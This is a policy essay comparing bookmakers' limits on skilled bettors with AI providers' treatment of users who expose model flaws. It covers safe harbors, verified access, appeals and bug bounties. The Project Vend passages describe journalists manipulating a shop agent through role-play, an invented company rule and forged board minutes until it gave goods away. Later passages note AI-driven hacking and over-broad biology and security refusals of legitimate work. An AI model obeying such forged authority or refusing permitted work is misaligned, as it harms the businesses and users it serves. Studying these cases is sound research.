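Mistakes also last longer in AI. A bookmaker's mistake about Saturday's match ends on Saturday, whereas a flaw in a model can last as long as people use the model. If the flaw in the earlier example with two finders disappeared by itself after one day, banning one finder would make it last only about seven minutes longer on average, instead of 50 days. A bookmaker makes new mistakes every week, but missing any one of them does little harm.

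The provider may not be able to tell whether the user is right. A match result settles every bet, and closing line value gives the bookmaker a good idea of a customer's skill before many results are in. Some AI errors are as easy to check. Anyone with a legal database can find out whether a precedent exists. But many users ask for advice, summaries or help with negotiation, where there may be no agreed answer. A person who complains about 500 bad answers could be an expert or a crank, and the provider might have to hire an expert to find out.

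People can fail to notice losses even when they are in dollars. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a 2026 experiment, AI agents bought and sold goods for the company's employees for a week, with an agent on each side of every deal. Some employees' agents were based on Claude Opus and others' on Haiku, a weaker model. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus agents earned $2.68 more per item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The 186 deals came to just over $4,000, or about $22 each, so a seller with the weaker agent lost roughly an eighth of the price of a typical item. The participants didn't clearly notice. Anthropic could see the difference because it designed the experiment and could compare the two models, which an ordinary seller can't do.

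A provider may do nothing even when a report is clearly correct. In the experience of Longpre and colleagues, the likelihood of any response varies dramatically between companies. An organization can act on a great many reports. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Linux developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026. But reports also take time to read. Torvalds said people on Linux's security list were spending all their time forwarding messages or explaining that somebody had fixed the bug weeks earlier. Beyond some point, another report of a known flaw can slow repairs.

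A provider may also understand a flaw and decide not to fix it. Barring an agent from giving any discounts, for example, would prevent foolish discounts but also rule out sensible ones. Once the provider has made that decision, it loses no useful information by banning a user who keeps demonstrating the flaw. A bookmaker that skews its odds on purpose is in much the same position.

### Project Vend

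AI agents that trade with customers make the errors most like a bookmaker's. If a shop's agent sells a sofa for less than the shop paid for it, the loss is an exact sum of money, nobody can reasonably dispute the mistake, and the shop bears most of the harm. Anthropic's lunchroom shop is the best-documented case.

In the first phase, in 2025, customers got free items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, as well as the discount codes and underpriced metal cubes. The shop lost money, and its steepest loss came from buying a large number of cubes to sell below cost. The agent also missed a chance to profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it didn't take up the offer.

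One employee tried to correct the agent directly by asking why it offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99 percent of its customers. The agent praised the point and later announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but Anthropic reports that the agent was offering them again within days. Telling a model about its mistake doesn't necessarily change how it behaves a week later, so someone had to tell the engineers.

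Anthropic's engineers then made several changes, which worked to different degrees. These included making the agent check prices before quoting them and always showing it what it had paid for its stock. Both changes resemble a bookmaker changing the odds, since they correct the price without restricting the customer.

The manager agent was less useful than the 80 percent fall in discounts suggests. It halved the number of free items, but it also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop still lost some of the money it saved on discounts. The shop also loses the full price on a refund, but only part of it on a discount. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite its manager, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

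Outsiders put the repairs to a harder test. Joanna Stern, a Wall Street Journal columnist, hosted the shop in her newsroom for three weeks in late 2025 and described the results in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The agent kept to its rules when only a handful of colleagues were in the chat, before Stern let in nearly 70 journalists.

Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, took more than 140 messages to persuade the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced that everything was free for a day. Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, told the agent that it had to stop charging under a company rule he had invented, and the agent cut every price to zero. It also gave away the PlayStation and the live fish, which brought the shop's losses to more than $1,000, although the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

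After a week, Anthropic replaced the agent with a version based on a newer model and added the manager. This version refused to cut its prices for a while. Long then came back with a forged document stating that the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun, and fake board minutes saying that the board had suspended the manager's authority and all for-profit sales. The manager accepted both documents, and everything was free again.

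This case supports the first premise. Nearly 70 people had access to the shop, but Long broke both versions. If Anthropic had banned her after the first week, the second version might have looked sound for longer. But this is only one case, and the trial lasted three weeks, so it doesn't show how soon one of her colleagues would have tried forging a document.

It also shows that some restrictions would suit AI providers poorly. Even a £5 bet reveals which side a customer favors, so Paddy Power's manual could describe certain skilled customers as a useful check on its odds. But a limit of 20 messages a day would have stretched Long's first trick over a week, and she might have given up before it worked.

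Anthropic had set up the shop to find flaws, and it treated the newsroom's tricks as a list of things to fix. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models, called the journalists the "most eloquent red teamers that I've ever seen". For Anthropic, $1,000 was a small price for three weeks of determined testing. Its response shows that a company can learn from customers who cheat it, but a furniture shop with the same losses would have less reason to be grateful. Graham also said the agent had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic sells, and both versions of the agent ran on models from 2025, so the newsroom's success is not a reliable measure of how easily customers can fool a shop today.

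The forged minutes were also a harder problem than the cheap cubes. An engineer can make an agent check what a cube cost, but can't make it ignore every document, because some contain real instructions. Even with full access to the shop's records, Anthropic and its partner could only guess that the agent may have lost track of its rules as its context window (the text a model can take into account at once) filled up.

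An ordinary shop that loses money through a model's errors usually rents the model and can't retrain it, so the obvious remedy is to ban the customer. The provider could improve the model, but it lost nothing on the sale. The public may have a much larger interest in a repair than either company, because other shops rent the same model.

### Harm to other people

A winning bettor takes money from a bookmaker, which can decide whether her information is worth the money it loses to her. Someone who gets past an AI model's safeguards may use the result against people who never agreed to that risk, and the provider can't accept it for them. Banning that person can prevent far greater harm than any found in betting.

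It also means a provider can be too lenient. Suppose a user sells jailbreaks before reporting them. The sales cost the provider nothing directly but do $50,000 of harm to strangers, and the provider bears 1 percent of that, or $500. If there are two finders and the flaw costs the same as before, a ban would cost the provider $1,250 in delay, so it keeps the user, even though a ban would have left the public $25,000 better off.

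In November 2026, three officials from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers were using programs that let an AI model search a target for weaknesses and try to break in through each one. The damage ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of systems. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the attacker only named the target and asked the model for a way in. After 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a weakness.

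Some of these attackers have very little skill. In July 2026, a security researcher told Axios (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026) that someone with no ransomware experience could potentially repeat a recent attack run by an AI agent. The agent had rewritten its own attack code in 31 seconds. It may also have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, in which case a victim's payment would not have reached the attacker.

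This evidence shows that the harm is real, but not how much of it a provider could prevent. Neither Johnson nor Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, says how many attacks there were. Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that exploitation had not yet risen to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. That is compatible with a marked rise in AI-driven attacks, because the NCSC says attackers are using old, familiar weaknesses. It adds that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

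The NCSC says the attackers relied on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An attacker can run an open model on his own computer, where there is no account to close. A reseller depends on accounts with a provider, but if the provider closes one, the reseller's customers can move to another. The CrowdStrike analyst said the safeguards on older open models are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who fails can start a new session and try again.

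Bans may still help. Insurance Business' *Anthropic AI used in state backed hacking* reports that Anthropic disrupted a Chinese state-sponsored group that had been using Claude Code to find vulnerabilities and steal login details. A group that loses access to a leading model may have to use a weaker one, so the popularity of open models among attackers could be a sign that providers' restrictions are working. The NCSC's findings can't settle this, because they don't show what the same attackers would have done with better models.

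For the fourth premise, the harm that matters is the extra harm a person could do with this provider's model rather than the next best one. That may be close to zero for an attack that an old open model can carry out, and very large for one that only the newest models can. The provider also has to identify the right accounts. The NCSC notes that the attackers' programs were originally designed for red teaming, so an account running one of them may belong to a criminal or to a company testing its own defenses.

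## Limits, verified access and safe harbors as alternatives to a ban

A provider that can't tell a criminal from a company testing its own defenses doesn't have to choose between closing the account and leaving it alone. It can limit what the user does, find out who they are, promise in advance not to punish certain kinds of testing, or give its reasons for a restriction and let the user appeal. A regulator can also oblige it to serve customers it would rather refuse. All of these keep some of the information that a ban would lose:

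| Alternative | What the provider can still learn | Harm it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Usage limit | Flaws that take few requests to find | Mass copying and repeated losses |
| Verified access | How identified users work, and where safeguards block them wrongly | Anonymous use of the riskiest abilities |
| Safe harbor | Flaws that testers report under agreed rules | Publication before the provider can fix a flaw |
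| Reasons and appeal | Which of its restrictions were mistakes | Lasting bans on innocent users |
| Duty to serve | Whatever users find within a guaranteed minimum | Bans on critics |

### Limits on messages and limits on money

The simplest usage limit is a cap on requests. It works well against people who copy a model by collecting thousands of its answers, but does little against someone with a working jailbreak, who may need only one request.

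A cap on requests can also make it harder for honest testers to measure how common errors are, though it still lets people collect examples of them. Suppose a model answers 2 percent of legal questions wrongly, and a tester wants to estimate that rate to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. She needs about 750 questions. At a cap of 50 a day, that takes 15 days, and the provider may change the model in the meantime. The same cap would hardly affect the teacher who publishes a few wrong answers a week.

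For the shop customer, a limit on money makes more sense. The shop can cap what its agent may give away, much as a bookmaker caps stakes. Suppose the agent can sell goods for up to £20 less than they cost but must send any cheaper offer to a member of staff. If a customer talks it into selling a £400 sofa for £40, the sale doesn't go through, and the shop finds out about the trick that day. A cap that applies to everyone is a repair, but the shop can also set a lower cap for one customer who keeps coming back. It also needs a limit on total losses, because 50 orders at a loss of £20 each would cost it £1,000.

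The closest equivalent for dangerous subjects is a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how a smaller AI system watches for risky biology requests to Claude Fable 5 and passes them to Opus 5, which knows less about biology. Anthropic applies this to all users, but a provider could apply it to a single account. The user could keep working, and the provider would still see their requests. A group seeking help with a weapon would get less help. But the private reporter could no longer test the strongest model, where a flaw in the safeguards matters most.

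### Verified access

With verified access, a provider loosens its safeguards for users who prove who they are. OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded such programs in 2026, mainly for people who work in computer security.

OpenAI started its cybersecurity program in February with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The Daybreak Blue tier gives members fewer refusals when they do defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers more advanced or unreleased models for simulated attacks. In September, the company committed $1 billion to helping people who defend essential services, partly through subsidized access to Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

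Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analyzing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack code | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

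Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Nearly all members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organizations that want Red Team Access also need background checks, devices they control, and evidence of their work, such as a professional certification or public credit for finding a flaw. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand, but it does not say how many people it has admitted. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

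These programs are of limited use for exposing AI errors, because they mostly serve people who use AI to find flaws in other software. Anthropic's usage policy, including its ban on unauthorized jailbreaking, still applies in full to every tier. A verified account would also be poorly suited to the private reporter's work. To learn whether an ordinary user can get past a safeguard, she has to test it from an ordinary account, where the safeguards are at full strength and Anthropic can still ban her.

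The rules for biology are stricter. OpenAI accepts only organizations, and the research has to fit the organization's mission, according to *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Members must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect someone has misused their access, and OpenAI can suspend them at its sole discretion without a refund. Its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, has been open to eligible organizations worldwide since September 11, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). A biologist who works alone can't join either program, even if she reliably finds model errors.

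### Complaints from people the safeguards blocked

In April 2026, security researchers complained that Anthropic's coding tool was refusing legitimate work. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Tim Becker tried to resume several sessions in which he had been developing exploits, and got the same error every time. Other researchers found that if Claude had flagged something earlier in a conversation, it could refuse even a harmless follow-up, so they had to start again, which one called "absolutely obnoxious".

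Biologists had a similar problem on a larger scale. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. It argued that misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. In August it narrowed the block, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests, so it evidently now considers most of those requests safe enough for Fable to answer. It still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design. It has since opened a verification program for life scientists that loosens the biology safeguards on some other models. OpenAI also admits, in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

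A wrongful block is itself an AI error, and the blocked user is well placed to report it. In a September email to a security user, Anthropic (2026) recommended first checking that the blocked work came from the approved organization's account, then sending the details through a form for suspected false positives. A banned user would have much less reason to fill in the form.

Verified users may also worry about how a provider uses their work. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) describes a message telling members of Daybreak Blue that OpenAI would use data from sessions on their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. This angered some members, who feared they would be training a competitor to their own businesses. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, said members could still opt out of training and that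 the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. If testers don't believe such assurances, they may keep their best methods off the platform, and the provider will learn less from them.

### The safe harbor proposal

A safe harbor protects people who test a provider's safeguards, without changing the safeguards themselves. Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds in 2024. Under a legal safe harbor, the provider promises not to sue good-faith testers. Under a technical one, it promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts. Both would cover testing for any behavior that the provider's usage policy forbids, whereas most existing promises covered only traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account.

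The legal promise would protect anyone, whatever their job, who reported flaws promptly, avoided damaging systems or using other people's data, and kept the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. In return, the provider would waive the terms that forbid such tests and, if somebody else sued the tester, say publicly that she had acted in good faith. If the provider and the tester disagreed about what counts as good faith, she would need the right to justify her conduct in court, so that the provider alone did not decide.

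A promise to keep accounts open is harder to design, because a provider has to decide within hours or days whether to close one. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and nonprofits approve researchers, who would use access keys that the provider could trace to the institution. The institution would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary of this sort for researchers who study Meta's social media data. Alternatively, researchers could register their plans:

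1. The researcher tells the provider who she is, where she works, which forbidden subjects she will test and when.
2. If the provider's systems flag her account, the provider looks for a registered plan. If there is none, it can suspend her.
3. If there is one, the provider checks that she belongs to a recognized institution, that the flagged requests fit the plan, and that she has kept to the rules on disclosure.
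4. If the provider suspends her anyway, she can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and should get an answer within a fixed time, such as 30 days. The provider can also ask her department whether it stands by her work.

The private reporter would do well under this system if she worked at a university and registered first. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, could have failed the check in step 3, since Longpre and colleagues' paper lists no institution for him. Longpre and colleagues also warn that companies could choose very few partner institutions or leave out the more critical ones. They report a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI makes it easier to get into its programs. Registration reduces favoritism only if someone other than the provider chooses the institutions.

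A researcher who posted a jailbreak before the agreed period ended would lose her protection. But the deadline would also put pressure on the provider. Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply when he reported a jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, and under a 90-day rule he would have been free to publish in January, unless publishing broke the law. Publishing a method that produces guidance on chemical weapons might be a bad outcome even if the company deserved it.

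Applied literally, the 90-day rule would leave the teacher worse off. She can now publish a wrong answer about the French Revolution the day she gets it, and making her wait three months would protect nobody. A sensible safe harbor would require confidentiality only for flaws that readers could use to do harm. It would not protect the shop customer, because he keeps the cheap sofas, or the group that exploits flaws without reporting them.

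### HackerOne's version, and US law

HackerOne runs a platform where companies receive reports of flaws from outside researchers. In January 2026, it published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support a researcher if someone else pursues a claim over the authorized work. HackerOne says the promise is in line with calls to extend safe harbors to AI research, including one in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others.

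HackerOne's guidelines fix one weakness of the promises that Anthropic and Meta made in 2024, which let the company alone decide who was acting in good faith. Under the guidelines, a company should not make that decision by itself or withdraw protection afterwards. If the company and the researcher can't agree, they should look to common practice in security research. The guidelines don't name anyone to settle the dispute if they still disagree.

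The safe harbor covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls, so a furniture shop could allow people to test its AI agent but couldn't waive the terms of the provider whose model it rents. The safe harbor also doesn't guarantee that a tester will keep her account, although a company that had exempted a test from its terms would struggle to justify a ban by citing those terms.

HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for traditional security research by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version. The announcement names Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but does not identify it or any other AI provider as an adopter. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own research programs, and that neither responded to its request for comment. Adopters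 can display a badge on their HackerOne page, so testers can check whether a company has adopted the AI safe harbor before they start.

Testers want safe harbors because two American laws could be used against them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around a technical barrier that protects copyrighted work. It isn't clear how either law applies to a jailbreak, and a researcher may not want to pay the legal fees to find out.

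In 2022, the Justice Department said prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it also "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A test that shows a model is biased, for example, may have nothing to do with security. Longpre and colleagues add that guaranteeing protection from prosecution may require a statute. No company can promise that protection, and in some places generating certain images is a crime even for a test.

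According to Longpre and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to describe their adversarial testing, whether their own staff or outsiders do it. This requirement gives regulators information about the testing a company has arranged, but it doesn't protect people who test without an invitation.

### Attackers who pose as researchers

Attackers can also apply for verified access. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 whose work looked like research into biological weapons. They had evaded its geographic restrictions and tried to hide what they were doing. Anthropic doesn't know whether they were trying to develop a pathogen.

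This kind of deception is a bigger problem for verified access than for a safe harbor. An impostor who gets verified access faces weaker safeguards. One who gets a safe harbor faces the same safeguards as everyone else and gains only more time to attack them before the provider closes his account. The protection also depends on his conduct, so he loses it if he uses what he finds. This is Longpre and colleagues' main answer to the objection. It works well for lawsuits, because a court can review the tester's conduct afterwards, but less well for keeping accounts open, because closing an account after an attack doesn't undo the attack.

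The more harm an impostor could do, the better an identity check has to be. Suppose 10,000 genuine testers and 100 attackers apply for access, and the check admits 9,000 of the testers and 10 of the attackers. If each admitted tester's work is worth $2,000 to the public and each admitted attacker does $1 million of extra harm, the program produces $18 million in benefits and $10 million in harm, so it is worthwhile. Without the check, all 100 attackers would get in and do $100 million of harm.

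If each attacker could do $10 million of harm, the 10 who passed the check would cost far more than the program was worth. The provider would need a stricter check, which would also turn away more genuine testers. This may be why both companies ask more of people who want help with riskier work. These figures are invented, and neither company has published its error rates. Longpre and colleagues accept that others may disagree about the risk of misuse and say the trade-offs need more empirical study.

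### Outsiders whom the company chooses

A provider can reduce the risk of impostors by picking its own testers. OpenAI vets outside red teamers for its network and assigns them to projects, although CyberScoop reports that some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year.

In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic went further, agreeing with the White House that by the end of the month each would set up its own safety team and hire an outside auditor to track how safe its models are, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their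 work.

If the company agrees, an auditor could see much more than a user can, including internal records and unreleased models. She also doesn't risk losing her account during a test. But the company selects her and presumably pays her, and Longpre and colleagues cite research on the conflicts of interest this creates. If she embarrasses the company, it can hire a different auditor the next year.

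Auditors will also look mainly for what their contracts cover. The controls the six companies promised are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so an auditor checking them has no particular reason to ask about the French Revolution or try to buy a sofa for £40. In the earlier example with two finders, hiring an auditor as skilled as the banned user would bring the average wait back down from 100 days to 50, but only for the kinds of flaw the auditor was looking for. Katherine Long, who twice got the newsroom shop to give everything away, is an investigative reporter, and few companies would have thought to appoint her as its auditor.

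### Reasons and appeals

A provider that restricts the wrong person may never discover its mistake unless she knows why she was restricted. Massachusetts has tried to solve this problem in betting. Its gambling regulator approved a rule, effective June 1, 2026, that made the state the first in America to require bookmakers to explain the limits they place on bettors.

*If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026) describes the Massachusetts rule, which gives a bookmaker 48 hours after limiting a customer to send a specific explanation. If it cuts her maximum bet from $75 to $50 and later to $25, it has to explain both cuts. It must also write to customers it limited before the rule existed, even years earlier. Bookmakers have to keep the notices so that the regulator can audit them. One bookmaker had suggested telling customers only that a limit was "due to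 a business decision", which a commissioner called "kind of offensive".

The notices that followed were only slightly more informative. Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* quotes one from DraftKings that cited "internal risk management purposes" and activity "indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency", meaning that the customer seemed to be looking for odds that were wrong. Most of the Fanatics notices that the site saw referred to a network of restricted users and possible arbitrage. A customer who had never heard of the other users would learn what the bookmaker suspected but not which of her bets had raised the suspicion, so she would find it hard to show that the bookmaker was mistaken.

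Explaining a limit doesn't raise it, but a bookmaker may find its own mistakes while preparing the explanation. The regulator had found that stake factors mostly stayed the same over six months, even when customers' results changed. According to Legal Sports Report, the commission's chair believed the rule would make bookmakers review how and why they limit people. It is too early to say whether they have removed any limits as a result. A rule like this also needs to cover closed accounts, or a bookmaker could avoid explaining a limit by closing the customer's account.

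An AI provider has a better reason than a shop to be vague about why it restricted someone. If it tells a group seeking weapons advice exactly which request gave it away, the group will word the next one differently. A shop doesn't run that risk by telling a customer that he has bought 12 sofas below cost. An AI provider could give suspected attackers only a general reason and show the full record to an independent reviewer, who would decide the appeal.

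Hiding the restriction itself is harder to defend. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 could give some AI researchers and developers deliberately weakened answers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. By contrast, when the restrictions on security and biology switch users to a weaker model, they see a notice. A secret limit can mislead people who study the model's errors, because they may record a deliberately weakened answer as a mistake. If they report it, they also waste the time of whoever investigates.

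Faster appeals also reduce the cost of a suspension. In the example with two finders, permanently banning one of them adds 50 days to the average wait for a fix, which costs the public $25,000 at $500 a day. If an appeal restores her account after 30 days, the suspension adds about 13 days and costs about $6,500. If the appeal takes two days, the cost falls to about $500.

### A duty to serve

A duty to serve would go further than an appeal by guaranteeing users some minimum access. Australian racing authorities impose a version of this duty on bookmakers, which must accept bets up to a certain size. If a bookmaker had to accept £50 bets from the informed bettor who gains an average of 6.4 percent, she would make an average of £3.20 a bet, compared with £32 at the normal maximum of £500 and 32 pence with a stake factor of 1 percent. She would have more reason to keep betting than with the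 stake factor, and the bookmaker would keep seeing which odds she thought were wrong. The bookmaker might recover the extra cost by offering everyone slightly worse odds.

The idea is harder to apply to AI because a provider that guarantees everyone 50 questions a day doesn't know how much harm one answer could do, whereas a bookmaker that accepts a £50 bet knows the most it can lose. The duty would therefore have to cover only ordinary subjects, with the usual safeguards in place. The teacher would benefit most, since her provider could no longer close her account over a column it disliked. The private reporter would gain little, because her tests involve getting around those safeguards.

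Even this modest duty would need an exception for people the provider reasonably believes are dangerous, and a broad exception would make the duty worthless. Longpre and colleagues propose a narrower pledge not to limit research because "it may be against the interests of our company". A provider that made this pledge could still ban a tester for safety reasons, but not for embarrassing it. The provider might be tempted to call embarrassment a safety problem, so the pledge would give testers little protection unless someone outside the company could check the provider's stated reason.

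## Paying users for the errors they find

A bounty gives a tester a reason to spend a week looking for flaws, if it pays enough and covers the kind of flaw she can find. A promise not to ban her protects her but doesn't give her that reason.

### From rules to payment

Anthropic runs a bounty on HackerOne for flaws in its software and infrastructure. Under its policy of May 2026, a report goes through these steps:

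1. Anthropic publishes the rules, which list the flaws it won't pay for and the methods it forbids.
2. The tester opens an account with a special email address and labels her requests with her HackerOne name.
3. When she finds a flaw, she exploits it only as far as she needs to prove that it exists. She then sends Anthropic a working demonstration and the steps to reproduce it.
4. Anthropic replies within three business days and decides, at its sole discretion, whether the flaw is real.
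5. It pays the first person whose report it can fully reproduce. Several flaws with one underlying cause earn one payment.
6. The tester can publish her finding after Anthropic confirms in writing that she may.

The labels in step 2 help providers tell why someone sent a prompt, which the logs of ordinary accounts don't record. A label doesn't prove good faith, but few attackers would want to sign their requests.

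An informed bettor agrees on the odds before the match, and if she wins, the bookmaker pays her without asking how she knew. A bounty hunter does the work first, and then the company decides whether her finding counts and what it is worth. Anthropic also forbids testers to demand payment as a condition of disclosure, so she can't bargain. That rule prevents extortion, but it also means that the company has her information before it names a price. Its main reason to pay fairly is that it wants more reports in future.

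### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for

OpenAI (2026) opened its public Safety Bug Bounty in March. The program pays for reports of agents that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's confidential information, and ways around its account controls, including ways to evade a ban. If a report shows that an attacker's text can hijack a user's agent, the attack must work at least half the time. The reward goes up to $7,500 for a serious flaw if the tester can reproduce it consistently and recommends a fix, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that OpenAI excludes flaws that are easy to find or already widely known.

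The 50 percent rule saves staff from investigating flukes, but it can exclude serious flaws. If an attacker hides instructions on a web page and they hijack one agent in ten, they will hijack about 100 of every 1,000 agents that visit. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold far too high for a similar reason. It also notes that, under its detailed rules, OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the tester can show that the result was not a one-off.

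The same post reports that the program had rewarded only six flaws, and that its average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust, but also suggests that too few people may know about the program or that OpenAI may define flaws narrowly to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

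General jailbreaks are outside this program. OpenAI has instead run separate bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology, open only to people it accepts or invites:

- OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got ChatGPT's agent to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000.
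- OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same prizes for GPT-5 a month later.
- OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from April to June, kept the $25,000 prize but cut the number of questions to five. It had no fixed prize for using several prompts.

Anthropic's security bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers. The company asks people to email these problems to a different address, without promising payment. Like OpenAI, it has a separate bounty for jailbreaks. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk field, and in 2025 it raised the maximum to $25,000. According to the forum post, it now offers up to $35,000 for new techniques that get detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Testers have to apply or be invited, show relevant experience and sign a non-disclosure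 agreement.

Google combined its rewards for AI flaws into one program in 2025. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws that cause "rogue actions" in its main products, such as an agent obeying instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. Bonuses can raise this to $30,000. Flaws that allow theft of sensitive data earn $15,000. In the roughly two years before the program began, Google paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products. It paid nearly $12 million across all its products in 2024.

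The programs treat the three kinds of flaw very differently:

| Kind of flaw | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bad decision by an agent | Up to $7,500 | Only if it involves a software flaw, such as a way around Claude Code's permission checks | Up to $30,000 with bonuses |
| Broken safeguard | Up to $25,000 in the biology rounds | Up to $35,000 for biology | Nothing for jailbreaks |

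The programs in the middle row cover the companies' own products, which usually don't include a furniture shop's sales agent, even if it runs on a provider's model. The shop's customer could be paid only if the shop had its own bounty.

### Why nobody pays for wrong answers

When OpenAI launched its first bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with its models' output because they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* adds that OpenAI thought such problems needed extensive specialist research.

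Another obstacle is the number of wrong answers. If a model gets one in 50 legal questions wrong, even a $10 bounty would attract people who use programs to ask it questions all day. The company would pay thousands of bounties and learn only that its model is sometimes wrong about law.

A provider that paid users for errors would also struggle to decide what counts as a duplicate. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for the fall of the Bastille and the wrong year for the execution of Louis XVI, those could be two flaws or one. Under Anthropic's rule that one underlying issue earns one bounty, a provider could argue that every false answer has the same cause and pay only for the first.

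A company could avoid these problems by paying for patterns of errors. Suppose the teacher submits 200 questions about revolutionary France and shows that the model gets 30 percent of them wrong, compared with 2 percent for history in general. That is a specific weakness, and engineers could measure whether they had fixed it. The company could check her answers on a random sample of the questions. The forum post suggests waiting until false answers become so rare that a company's own tests stop finding new ones, and then paying for each one users report. That would keep the cost down, but users would not be paid for finding mistakes while they are most common.

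### What a bounty is worth to the finder

Suppose a tester spends 40 hours trying to hijack one of OpenAI's agents. She has a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw that qualifies, and a 40 percent chance that someone else has already reported any flaw she finds. Even if every successful report earned the $7,500 maximum, her expected reward would be 0.05 × 0.60 × $7,500 = $225, or under $6 an hour. At the average reward of $250, she could expect $7.50 for the week.

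A tester with a 50 percent chance of success would make an average of $2,250 at the maximum reward, or about $56 an hour. A prize that is not worth pursuing for most users can therefore be a reasonable wage for someone who finds flaws reliably. A bookmaker would limit such a customer, but OpenAI has begun to pay such people extra. In November 2026, it added a five-tier loyalty scheme, with larger bonuses at the higher tiers, to its bounty for ordinary security flaws, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

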